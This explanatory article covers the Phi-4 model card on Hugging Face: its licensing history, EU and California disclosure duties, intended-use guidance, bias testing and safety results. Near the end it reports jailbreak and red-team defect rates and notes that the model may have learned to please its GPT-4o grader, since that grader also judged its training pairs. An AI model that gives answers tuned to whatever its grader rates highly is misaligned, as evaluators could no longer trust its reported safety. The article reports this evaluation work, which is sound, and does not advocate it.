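# The Phi-4 Model Card on Hugging Face: License, Intended Use and Limitations

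## What the model card is and how Phi-4 reached Hugging Face

Phi-4 is a language model from Microsoft Research that takes in text, mainly English, and produces text. It has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Microsoft built it for reasoning, especially in mathematics, and trained it partly on synthetic data, which is text that other AI models wrote for training. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024 on Azure AI Foundry, its cloud service for AI models (since renamed Microsoft Foundry), and in January 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The Hugging Face release includes a model card, a short document that explains what the model is, what it is for, how Microsoft tested it and where it fails.

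### Weights, repositories and model cards

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests can change or withdraw the model whenever it likes. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model, alter it or train it further without the company's involvement. The company can then influence how the model is used mainly through the license and documentation, so the wording of a model card matters more for an open model than for a hosted one.

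Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a folder of files with a record of changes, called commits. Outsiders can propose commits on the repository's discussion pages. Microsoft's *phi-4* repository holds the weights in six files totaling about 29 gigabytes, along with a license, configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model processes. The model card is README.md, a text file of less than 14 kilobytes in the same repository. Hugging Face displays it as the repository's front page and takes the license label and search tags from a few lines of metadata at the top of the file.

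*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card as a standard report that would let people compare models before deployment on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as on the usual performance metrics. A central idea was that developers should report how a model performs for different groups of people, so that a buyer or regulator can judge whether it will treat some of them worse. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists the proposal's nine headings, which cover the model, its intended use, the factors that may affect performance, the metrics, the training data, the test data, the results, ethical questions, and caveats with advice.

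### The parts of the card

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* (2024) opens with a link to Microsoft Research's technical report on the model, followed by a summary table. The table covers the developer, architecture, context length, training run, release date and license. The context length, which is how much text the model can handle at once, is 16,000 tokens, or pieces of words. One row describes the model in a few sentences that mix fact with praise. The praise includes "precise instruction adherence" and "robust safety measures", but the table has no figures to support either phrase.

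The next part, on intended use, has two rows. In the first, Microsoft recommends Phi-4 for research and as a component of AI products, especially where memory is limited, answers must come quickly or the task needs reasoning. The second, labeled "Out-of-Scope Use Cases", contains general advice for developers and a statement that the card does not change the license, but no list of excluded uses.

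Microsoft's "Data Overview" section divides the training data into filtered public documents, synthetic "textbook-like" material, acquired academic books and question sets, and examples of good chat answers. About 8% of the data is multilingual. The section also lists the seven benchmarks, or standard tests, whose results appear later in the card.

The safety part of the card begins with post-training, which follows the main training run. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Microsoft combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, with direct preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Microsoft's AI Red Team then tested the model by trying to make it misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, acting both as ordinary users and as attackers. The card calls this team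 "independent", which can only mean independent of the developers, since its members work for Microsoft. The card describes the kinds of attack the team tried but gives no results, such as how often the attacks succeeded, so readers have to go to the technical report for more.

The model card covers capabilities in more detail, with a "Model Quality" table that compares Phi-4 with six other models using scores from simple-evals, OpenAI's public test framework. Microsoft included both favorable and unfavorable results for Phi-4, including a very low score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Microsoft also acknowledges in a footnote that two of the scores for Meta's Llama 3.3 are lower than those Meta reported, perhaps because that model has trouble with the strict answer format.

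The "Usage" section gives the chat format that suits the model best and a few lines of code. The card closes with "Responsible AI Considerations", where Microsoft describes five kinds of limitation, including weaker performance outside English and unreliable information, and advises developers on matters such as high-risk uses and misuse.

The card covers most of the topics in the nine headings of 2019 under other names, but it lacks the group analysis. Microsoft warns that speakers of less common varieties of English may get worse results and that the model may reinforce stereotypes. The card measures neither, and it gives each benchmark result as one overall number per model. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* also records a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect. The concern fits the Phi-4 card, in which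 Microsoft addresses developers throughout and mentions other people mainly as groups that the model may misrepresent or as end-users whom the developer should inform.

### From Azure to Hugging Face

Microsoft announced Phi-4 on December 12, 2024 in *Introducing Phi-4*, a post by ecekamar on its Azure blog. The post now directs readers to both Azure and Hugging Face, but that wording dates from a revision on January 8, 2025. Computerworld reported in *Microsoft introduces Phi-4, an AI model for advanced reasoning tasks* (2024) that Phi-4 was originally available on Azure under the Microsoft Research License Agreement (MSRLA), a non-commercial research license, and would come to Hugging Face the following week. The license for the Hugging Face release was still unclear. In the December text of *Microsoft releases full Phi-4 model with weights under MIT license* (2024), The Decoder expected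 a release "likely under a research license". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, hoped for the MIT license, a short permissive license that Microsoft had used for earlier Phi models, but on December 15, in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), he called the matter "not yet clear".

The following week passed without an official release, but unofficial copies were already on Hugging Face. Willison found some in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and got one of them to work from an 8.4-gigabyte download. In *phi-4 / README.md*, one uploader described the files as a mirror of the Azure model and said the tokenizer seemed "a bit off". Another, amgadhasan, added a note in *Update README.md* that the model came from the official Azure release. Shital Shah, who works at Microsoft, wrote that many people had asked for the weights and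 that a few had uploaded "bootlegged" ones, as quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft open sources Phi 4 model trained mostly on synthetic data*.

The official release came on January 8, 2025, almost three weeks after the end of the promised week. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/phi-4*, noted the same day that the model was "now officially under an MIT license". The release put the weights on Hugging Face, where previously Microsoft had offered them only through Azure, although SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources its Phi-4 small language model* (2025) describes it as a release of code. According to Microsoft Research's *Phi-4* (2025), a short summary from the same month, the weights were available under the MIT license on both Azure and Hugging Face. The summary does not explain the delay.

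Microsoft released Phi-4 under the MIT license on January 8, 2025, 27 days after the research release on Azure. The model card lists only the Azure launch date, December 12, 2024, as the release date. The license row directly below it reads "MIT", so readers could infer that the MIT release also happened in December. For a legal file or a history of open models, the correct date for the open release is the one in January.

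### Versions of the card

The files in the repository are older than its public opening. According to Microsoft's *Commit History* for the card, Gustavo de Rosa uploaded the first files on December 11, 2024, a day before the Azure launch. In the repository's third discussion, *Update README.md*, opened the same day, a Microsoft employee, weish (2024), proposed a change labeled "Edited release date to Dec 12", and de Rosa's account, gugarosa, merged it within the day. The discussion also shows five earlier commits, including the first upload, two changes to the card's tags and an update to the tokenizer files. Microsoft therefore had the Hugging Face version largely ready when it launched on Azure, and somebody deliberately matched the card's date to that launch.

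It is not known when Microsoft chose the MIT license. The license file also belongs to a commit dated December 11, but the message on that commit mentions only a value in a configuration file. The first upload has one identifier in the discussion and a different one in the card's later history, from which the small edits have disappeared. Someone at Microsoft probably condensed the history before opening the repository. A developer who does this can keep the old dates, so the license file may have been added after December 11.

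A community copy of Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card* preserves an earlier version of the text. It lists the license as "MSRLA" in the license row and "other" in the metadata. It lacks the current card's links to the technical report and to a data summary, a file about the training data. Otherwise it matches the current card, including a grammatical error ("Our models is not specifically designed"). The copy already gives December 12 as the release date, and its license link leads to Microsoft's repository on Hugging Face. If the uploader changed nothing, Microsoft wrote the card for Hugging Face while the research license was still in force.

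Both missing links came later. *Add Phi-4 Technical Report Link*, a two-line change by the Hugging Face employee cfahlgren1, added the first on the day of the public release. Until then, the card referred readers to the technical report for details on safety but did not link to it. The second link leads to Microsoft's (2025) data summary, dated November 24 of that year. It is the last bullet in a list of risks at the very end of the card, directly after fraud, spam and malware, where few people would look for information on training data.

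By September 2025 Microsoft had also accepted changes to the tokenizer settings from Unsloth, a company that makes tools for training models, and had altered the configuration so that standard software would recognize the model. The weights had not changed since the first upload. The card has no version number or list of changes, so developers have to read the commit history to find out whether a copy from January 2025 behaves like a later one. The card's account of risks and safety tests has not changed since the launch, so it includes nothing that users learned about Phi-4 after its release.

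### Availability in 2026

Phi-4 is still widely used for a model of its age. In July 2026, Hugging Face showed 760,936 downloads for the preceding month, though this is not a count of users, since automated systems may download the same files many times.

Microsoft's Azure catalog gives much less information about *Phi-4* than the Hugging Face card. In November 2026 the Azure page included the description, the architecture, the passage on training data, a link to the technical report and a few quick facts. It had no benchmark scores and no sections on intended use, safety tests or limitations. In December 2024 Willison quoted a warning from the Azure page that most of the code in the training data is Python. That warning is no longer on the Azure page, but it still appears in the same words in the Hugging Face card.

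Microsoft will soon retire the version of Phi-4 hosted on Azure. In June 2026 its retirement schedule still listed the model as generally available, with no end date. By December 6 the schedule gave a retirement date of January 17, 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*. Microsoft will retire four other Phi-4 models the same day. It removes retired models from service, and every request to them returns an error. The catalog page labels Phi-4 "Preview", which conflicts with the schedule. A model's status determines how much warning customers get, because Microsoft promises at least 60 days' notice for generally available models and only 30 for previews.

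Microsoft lists Phi-4 itself as a replacement, on a different service. *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute* (Bableshwar, 2026) describes that service as a way to run open models on dedicated graphics processors. The customer picks a model and pays an hourly rate, and Microsoft provides the hardware and maintains the software. Applications that call the current hosted version will have to move to that service, to another provider or to their owners' machines. The schedule covers only Microsoft's cloud, so it does not affect the weights on Hugging Face or copies that people have already downloaded.

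## What the MIT license permits and what stays undisclosed

The MIT license lets anyone run, change and sell Phi-4, but it does not require Microsoft to disclose how it made the model. A company can therefore build a business on Phi-4 while knowing little about its training data.

### The license clause by clause

Microsoft's MIT License for Phi-4 is a short text with a grant of rights, one condition and a disclaimer. The grant gives anyone who obtains a copy the right, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. Sublicensing means passing the rights on to others under one's own terms. The grant has no end date and no limits on purpose, country or number of users.

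The license requires all copies and substantial portions to include Microsoft's copyright notice and the permission notice. Developers do not have to publish their changes, tell Microsoft about them or mention Phi in a product's name.

In the disclaimer, Microsoft offers the files "as is" and rejects liability for any damage from their use. It gives no warranty that the model is fit for a particular purpose or that using it won't infringe anyone's rights. The lack of a warranty against infringement matters more for a language model than for most software. If a publisher claims that Phi-4 reproduces passages from its books, a company that deployed the model has no warranty from Microsoft to rely on.

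The license covers "software and associated documentation files" and does not mention weights, because its wording is much older than language models. Microsoft clearly intends the license to cover the weights, since the company put both in the same repository and the Hugging Face card lists the model's license as MIT. The license also does not mention patents or trademarks, so it gives no express right to use Microsoft's name or logo.

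### The research license and the Phi-2 precedent

The MSRLA, under which Phi-4 first appeared on Azure, was much stricter. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalog of software licenses, includes a generic version titled *Microsoft Research License Terms*, though the wording varies a little between releases. The license allows use solely for "non-commercial, non-revenue generating, research purposes". Users may not share or publish the materials, or host them as a stand-alone service for others. They may send modifications back to Microsoft, which then has a permanent right to use and sell them. Researchers may publish papers about their results if the papers contain no substantial part of the materials. The license caps the damages a user can recover from Microsoft at five dollars.

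Microsoft had already moved Phi-2, a smaller predecessor, from this license to MIT. It uploaded a license for Phi-2 on December 13, 2023 and replaced it on January 5, 2024, according to the license history (Microsoft, 2023). The next day, Willison (2024) wrote in *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT* that the model "just got significantly more interesting".

In the weeks in between, the research license caused trouble for a developer, doberst, who had fine-tuned Phi-2 for a particular task. In the discussion *finetuning + publishing on HF permitted?*, he asked Microsoft whether putting the result on Hugging Face would count as forbidden distribution. Other users gave him conflicting answers. One thought any upload was distribution, however good the intention, while another saw it as the kind of research sharing that Microsoft wanted. A third advised him to publish and see whether Microsoft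 objected.

After hearing nothing from Microsoft, doberst published two models with a link to the research license and a note in bold that they were for research only. Microsoft's only reply came later from Gustavo de Rosa, who would also upload the Phi-4 files. He wrote that the license had changed to MIT and closed the discussion. The change made the question irrelevant for Phi-2 but didn't answer it. The generic text favors the strict reading, since it forbids users to "share, publish, distribute or lend" the materials.

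### One company under both licenses

Suppose an insurance software company fine-tunes Phi-4 on claims letters, sells the resulting assistant to insurers and publishes the new weights on Hugging Face.

The MSRLA would prohibit each of the company's steps, because the fine-tuning serves a commercial purpose, the sale brings in revenue and the publication distributes Microsoft's material. The company would need a separate agreement with Microsoft. A university group could do the same fine-tuning for research and write a paper about it, but it could not give other researchers the weights to check.

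Under the MIT license, the company may do all three. It has to include Microsoft's notice with the published weights and any copy it delivers to an insurer. Insurers that only send requests to the company's server receive no copy, so the company doesn't have to give them the notice. The company may also keep its own version secret or license it on closed terms.

In *What does Phi-4 tell us about Open Source licenses?*, a post shared on the Open Source Initiative's forum, Kornilova writes that developers can fine-tune Phi-4 "without attribution". She contrasts this with Meta's Llama 3, whose derivatives must have "Llama" in their names. Phi-4 has no such naming rule, but a developer who distributes a fine-tuned version must still keep the copyright notice. Kornilova also points out that developers may use Phi-4's output to train other models, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this use of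 their models' output.

### Why the card's cautions are not license terms

Microsoft's recommendations in the card, such as assessing the model before using it for health or legal advice, are not license conditions. Microsoft states that nothing in the card is "a restriction or modification to the license". A developer who ignores the recommendations may be careless but does not breach the license, so Microsoft cannot withdraw permission on that ground.

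The same sentence was already in the early version of the card that listed the MSRLA, but it had a different effect there. Because the card could not modify the license, its recommendation of Phi-4 as a building block for AI features did not give anyone permission to sell such features.

The MIT license does not exempt developers from other laws. An insurance software company, for example, needs a lawful basis for training on claims letters that contain personal data, and the license does not provide one. Microsoft reminds developers in the model card that they must obey privacy and trade rules. That reminder could also matter in a lawsuit, where a court might ask whether a developer knew about a risk and did nothing.

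Meta's license for Llama 3.3, one of the models in the card's comparison table, incorporates an acceptable use policy, so Meta can end the license of a user who violates the policy. The policy forbids, among other things, the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, whereas Microsoft only advises developers to be careful in those areas.

Meta's use policy lets it act against a company that misuses Llama without waiting for a regulator, and the threat of losing the license may deter businesses that depend on the model. But a fraudster running a model on a private computer will ignore the policy, and Meta will probably never find out. Honest companies have to ask lawyers whether an unusual product is allowed. The policy is therefore most useful against identifiable companies, which are also the easiest for regulators and courts to reach. By choosing the MIT license, Microsoft gave up a little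 control and made Phi-4 much simpler to use.

### Open weights, open source and open source AI

News reports in January 2025 said that Microsoft had "open-sourced" Phi-4. The card calls it an "open model", which is vaguer and safer. Three standards are in use, and Phi-4 meets two of them:

- A model has open weights if anyone can download them. Phi-4 does.
- A model has an open-source license if the license meets the OSI's criteria for software. The MIT license does.
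- A model is "open source AI", under the definition that the OSI adopted in October 2024, if the developer also publishes the code used to train and run it, along with enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Phi-4 does not meet this standard.

The *Phi* entry (2026) in the European Open Source AI Index, a Dutch-supported database that rates models on openness, credits Microsoft for the weights, the license and the model card. The index found no datasets and no source code for training, post-training or evaluation. It found only "very generic claims about filtering for high quality" on the content of the data.

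Kornilova thinks this gap matters because knowing what went into a model is the most reliable way to judge what it might produce. Microsoft's main idea for Phi is that a smaller amount of good data can train a better model than a large amount of web text, but it has not defined "good" precisely enough for anyone else to apply the standard. She also wants more detail on the post-training data, which strongly affects what the model refuses to do.

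Microsoft has a partial excuse for withholding the training data, since some of it comes from books that the company acquired but probably has no right to republish. But when a developer cannot share data, the OSI's definition calls for a description instead. Book contracts also don't explain why Microsoft hasn't released the training code. These omissions have little practical effect on most developers, who can run and adapt Phi-4 without the original data. They matter more to researchers who want to reproduce the model and to authors who want to know whether Microsoft used their work.

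### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The license also affects what Microsoft must disclose by law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. Under a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations. Microsoft trained Phi-4's 14 billion parameters on 9.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter and token. That is above that threshold but well below 10<sup>25</sup>, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A free license brings no exemption for models with that risk.

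Providers of other models under free and open-source licenses do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model freely. The MIT license qualifies, but the MSRLA would not, because its research-only phrase appears word for word in one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. Llama 3.3's license would probably fail too, since Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license. A use policy limited to proportionate safety terms need not disqualify a license.

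The exemption also requires the provider to publish information on the model's use, including at least its inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. Microsoft covers all of these in the model card, which helps it avoid more demanding paperwork.

Even for open models, Microsoft must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission keeps these duties because a free license does not necessarily reveal much about the data or copyright compliance.

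Both have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before then, including Phi-4, have until August 2, 2027. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, confirms that the recent amendments known as the AI Omnibus did not change this timetable. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

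The company in the insurance example would probably have no such duties for its version. In the Commission's view, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Phi-4, that would mean training on over three trillion tokens, far more than any company's claims letters would contain.

### What the data summary answers

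Microsoft's data summary for Phi-4 is dated November 24, 2025, well before the EU deadline. It repeats the card's description of the training data and adds that Microsoft finished collecting the data by June 30, 2024, first used the dataset for training on October 1 and does not collect new data to update the model. Microsoft chose the data mainly to improve reasoning, especially in science, mathematics and code.

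The file gives the amount of text as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. This range is so wide that it is almost useless, because the EU's official form offers only three broad ranges. The card gives a much more exact figure.

Most of the other answers are "yes" with no further detail. The table compares them with what the European Commission asks for in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

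| Subject | Microsoft's answer | Details in the EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Used | Names and links for the large ones, a description of the rest |
| Commercially licensed data | Used | Type of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | "Cannot be provided" | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description |
| Web scraping | No entry | Crawlers, dates and the top 10% of domains by volume |
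| Data from users of Microsoft's products | No entry | Whether Microsoft used it, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Used | Names of the models that generated it |
| Copyright | Microsoft follows the law | Steps taken to respect owners' opt-outs |

Microsoft's strangest answer is about other private datasets. Asked whether it had obtained any, it replied that it could not say because the underlying data was unavailable, for example through "loss, corruption, or other access limitations", but did not specify which of these happened. A company would normally know from its contracts and invoices whether it had obtained a dataset, even if the files were gone. The EU accepts gaps in summaries for older models only if the provider states and justifies them, and a list of possible causes is a weak justification.

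Microsoft also does not say whether it used personal data, answering only that it follows the relevant laws. The Phi-4 Technical Report gives more detail on synthetic data and names OpenAI's GPT-4 as a teacher model for the Phi family.

The file does not mention the AI Act, and Microsoft may have written it partly for California. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a state law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Its first deadline was January 1, 2026, five weeks after the date on Microsoft's file. Several questions in the file, including those on trademarks and patents, aggregate consumer information and data cleaning, are absent from the EU template but closely match items in the California law. The file therefore looks like one form made for both laws. That would explain its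 unusual structure, but not the evasive answers, because the California law also requires developers to say whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material.

### The AI Accountability Lab's assessment

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the file against the EU template. In its evaluation of Microsoft's summary, dated March 31, 2026, Phi-4 scored 33.3% for transparency, a D, and 24.54% for usefulness, an F.

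In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each check earns one point, half a point or none, weighted by importance. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension. One evaluator scored each summary and another verified the result, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two independent gradings, because the second evaluator worked from the first one's scores.

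The section scores are more informative than the grades because they show that Microsoft filled in the easy parts of the form but left out most of what an author or a privacy regulator would want to know. Microsoft received 87% for the transparency of the document, which has a version number and a date, and 71% for general information. It received 4% for public datasets, 9% for synthetic data, and zero for both scraped data and user data.

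The grades should not be read as a legal verdict. Blankvoort and colleagues found no label identifying the file as the EU summary and were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as one. They graded it because its structure resembles the template and because people looking for the summary would probably take it for one. They also counted optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers who disclose more than the minimum. They misdescribe one question as being about "public data" and criticize Microsoft's reply about obeying privacy law as irrelevant to it. The question in the file is about personal data, so the reply is relevant, though it doesn't give a yes or no.

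None of this makes up for the sections Microsoft left empty. Small teams filled in the same form far better. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, scored 93% for transparency with its Apertus models. The same researchers, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), noted in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that Microsoft's was the only one of the five summaries to fail.

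Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency laws reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices and standards behind it. Even a perfect summary of Phi-4's training data could omit those standards, because the EU form has no field in which Microsoft would have to define "high-quality" data.

The AI Accountability Lab's pages show no reply from Microsoft and no newer version of the file. The lack of a reply means little, because the researchers asked for meetings only with the four providers that had labeled their summaries, which seems to exclude Microsoft. By December 2026 the Lab had found 80 summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* ranks Phi-4 last among those graded, with the only F. Microsoft's summaries for several newer models received a C+ for transparency, so the company can evidently write better ones, and it has until August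 2, 2027 to do so for Phi-4.

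## Intended uses, out-of-scope uses and safety guidance

In the card, Microsoft recommends Phi-4 for language-model research and as a "building block" for AI features, mainly in English, when memory or computing power is limited, speed matters or the task needs reasoning.

Microsoft explained these conditions a little further in a January 2025 leaflet. Phi-4 runs on a single graphics processor, so an organization can use it without a data center. Its small size also lets it answer faster, which suits real-time applications. A clinic might choose Phi-4 to keep patient records on its own server, and the maker of a math tutor might choose it for its reasoning. The card doesn't specify whether a use should meet one condition or all of them, but the sensible reading is that one is enough.

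These are reasons to choose a small model over a large one, but they give little information about which tasks Phi-4 can do safely. The phrase "building block" matters more for safety because it implies that someone else will build the rest of the product, including the interface, the filters and the checks on the model's answers. Most of Microsoft's advice in the card depends on this division of labor.

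### The three out-of-scope entries

An out-of-scope use is one that the developer did not design or test the model for. A reader might expect a list of examples under this heading, such as medical diagnosis. Microsoft gives none. It states that it did not design or evaluate the model for "all downstream purposes" and adds three entries:

- Developers should consider the common limitations of language models when they choose a use, then test for problems with accuracy, safety and fairness and reduce them, especially in high-risk settings.
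- Developers should obey the laws that apply to their use, such as those on privacy and trade. This entry also mentions the model's focus on English, which is not a legal matter.
- Nothing in the card changes the license.

The Phi-4 model card tells developers only that Microsoft may not have tested the model for their particular product and that they are responsible for testing it themselves.

General wording is defensible because Microsoft cannot foresee every product people will build on a general-purpose model, and readers might take a list of bad uses as approval of everything else. A model's suitability also depends on what the product needs. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, then re-ranked the best 15 using weights chosen for different uses. Phi-4 came eighth for research, ninth for customer chatbots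 and last for coding assistants.

But this only explains why Microsoft did not list every unsuitable use. It could still have named a few, as it did for a later Phi-4 model. The out-of-scope entry on the Azure page for *phi 4 reasoning* begins with the statement that the model is "designed and tested for math reasoning only". The card for *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, a smaller model from February 2025, has nearly the same general text as the Phi-4 card but puts it under the heading "Use Case Considerations", which describes the text better.

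The Phi-4 card's one clear exclusion is in the list of limitations near the end, not in the out-of-scope row. Microsoft writes there that the model "is not intended to support multilingual use".

### Guidance on five areas of risk

The card ends with advice on five areas. Microsoft calls the first "allocation", meaning decisions that affect people's legal status or access to resources and opportunities, such as housing, jobs and credit. It warns that models may be unsuitable for these decisions without further assessment and "additional debiasing techniques", which are changes to the data, model or output that reduce unequal treatment of groups. Microsoft does not specify here who should do this work. In practice it falls to the company that builds the application, because Microsoft does not know the decision or the people it affects.

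The second area is high-risk scenarios, where an unfair, unreliable or offensive answer could cause large losses or harm. Microsoft's examples are legal and health advice. Developers should judge whether the model is suitable and add safeguards to the product built on it. For instance, a health service might have a nurse approve each answer.

To limit misinformation, Microsoft says developers should tell end-users that they are dealing with an AI system, and can collect feedback on wrong answers. Developers can also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a chosen set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt, so the model can draw on them instead of what it learned in training. The developer still has to keep the documents accurate, and the model may misinterpret them.

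For harmful content, developers should assess the model's output in context and use safety classifiers, which detect harmful text so that the product can block it. The last area, misuse, covers fraud, spam and malware. Developers are responsible for ensuring that their applications do not break the law.

Microsoft "highly" recommends safety services such as its own Azure AI Content Safety. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, though the card also allows for other classifiers and custom solutions. A developer who chose Phi-4 to keep data on an isolated computer would need a filter that also runs on that computer.

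Microsoft thus leaves almost all the work to developers. In the card, it does not promise to monitor how people use Phi-4 or to fix problems they report. It also does not distinguish between a company that builds a product and a customer that uses the product to make decisions, although the two may know very different things about the people affected.

### Example: ranking rental applicants in Spanish

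Suppose a company uses Phi-4 to read rental applications in Spanish and rank the applicants for landlords. Landlords and their suppliers already use language models to screen messages from tenants and summarize applications, according to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a paper on dialect bias.

The MIT license allows the tool, and the out-of-scope row does not exclude it, but other parts of the card give strong reasons against it. The tool would work in Spanish, which Microsoft does not intend the model to support, and housing is the first example in the card's warning about allocation. The company would therefore have to show that the tool works well in Spanish and treats applicants fairly. The card provides no test for either, and no standard for deciding when the result is good enough.

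The rental company could test for discrimination by submitting the same application under different names and comparing the ranks. This resembles paired testing, which investigators have long used to detect racial steering, the practice of directing buyers to different areas by race. They send out pairs of testers who have similar backgrounds and needs but differ in race or another protected trait. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes this use of paired testing under the US Fair Housing Act and cites an audit that found racial steering by GPT-4.

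Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, concluded that the result of such a test depends more on its design than on demographic bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about job, loan and medical triage cases that differed only in the person's name. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The rental company should therefore test the ranking itself, since scoring applicants one at a time might give a different result. It should also shuffle the order of the applications, because otherwise an applicant could lose an apartment due to their place in the file.

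The company also can't assume that it knows which group a model will disadvantage. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models with paired résumés, found that the direction of racial bias reversed between older and newer models. It also reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The case concerns hiring, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday did anything wrong, but it shows that a supplier of screening software may have to defend itself in court over its customers' decisions.

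Two of the safeguards in the card would do little to protect the applicants. A content filter detects hateful or violent text, so it would not flag a list of names in a biased order. The advice to inform end-users covers only people who interact with the system, in this case the landlord, so an applicant might never learn that a model had ranked them.

Microsoft lists Spanish among Phi-4-mini's supported languages and had its red team test the model in Spanish, but the model's card has the same warning about allocation, word for word. The company would do better to use either model only to extract facts such as income and move-in date, check them against the documents, and let the landlord apply published criteria.

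### Safety training and test results

The card and the technical report describe the same safety training, but only the report gives amounts. In the main run of supervised fine-tuning, Microsoft included safety examples among about 8 billion tokens of data. It then trained the model in two rounds on pairs of better and worse answers. Pairs for safety or for teaching the model to admit that it does not know something made up 3,000 of about 250,000 in the first round (roughly 1%) and about 44,000 of 842,000 in the second (roughly 5%). These shares are small, but the amount of data alone does not determine how well a model learns to refuse.

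The test results also appear only in the report. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, simulated the user in test conversations and then scored the harm in each answer from 0 (none) to 7 (severe). The defect rate is the share of answers at or above a chosen score. DR1 covers scores of 1 and up, including mild harm, while DR3 covers only scores of 3 and up. A rate of 0.073 means that 7.3% of answers reached the threshold.

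The table shows Phi-4's defect rates beside those of two models from other companies. Lower is better.

| Test | Lowest score counted | Phi-4 | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party content (books, news, recipes, songs) | 1 | 0.121 | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| Continuing harmful text | 3 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Summarizing harmful text | 3 | 0.102 | 0.082 | 0.103 |
| Jailbreaks | 1 | 0.073 | 0.130 | 0.114 |

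A jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its safety training. Phi-4 did better on jailbreaks than Phi-3 14B, its predecessor of the same size, which had a rate of 11.1%. Its rate for third-party content was 12%, about half of Phi-3 14B's 25.1%. The lower rate helps companies worried about copyright, since Microsoft offers no warranty against infringement, but it is still high for a publisher or a school.

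Phi-4's worst result relative to the other models was for continuing harmful text. It did so more often than all four outside models in the report, and at almost three times the rate of Llama-3 8B. A company building a writing assistant that continues users' text would want to know this before choosing a model, but the model card doesn't mention it.

The report also includes a grounding score, which measures from 0 to 5 how closely an answer follows the information in the prompt. Phi-4 scored 4.619, a little below Llama-3 8B at 4.672 and Phi-3 14B at 4.787. Retrieval-augmented generation, which Microsoft suggests for reducing misinformation, depends on this ability, so developers who use it should test Phi-4's grounding themselves.

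There are three reasons to treat the figures with caution. The safety chapter does not give the number of conversations behind each rate, so small differences may be due to chance. GPT-4o graded the tests and also judged many of the answer pairs used to train Phi-4, so Phi-4 may have learned to give answers that GPT-4o rates highly. The outside models are also older and smaller than some of those in the card's benchmark table, which includes Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

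Even so, readers of the card would have learned more from a few imperfect numbers than from a list of methods. The numbers need not take up much room. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) summarizes automated safety tests of a later Phi-4 model in two defect rates, 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for images.

### Red-teaming and independent tests

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested Phi-4 for two weeks. According to the technical report, the team found that the model behaved much like the Phi-3 family and had strong defenses against deliberate attacks. The team also found several risky behaviors, which Microsoft addressed with more safety training. The Phi-4 Technical Report does not specify what these behaviors were or whether the team retested the model after that training.

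Microsoft concludes in the report that "further red teaming is required" to find risks in a broader range of scenarios and types of harm. The card omits this sentence, so its readers don't learn that Microsoft considered its red teaming incomplete. Microsoft is more candid in the Phi-4-mini card, where it names the eight languages and four subjects that the red team covered and acknowledges that the model may be easier to manipulate in long conversations.

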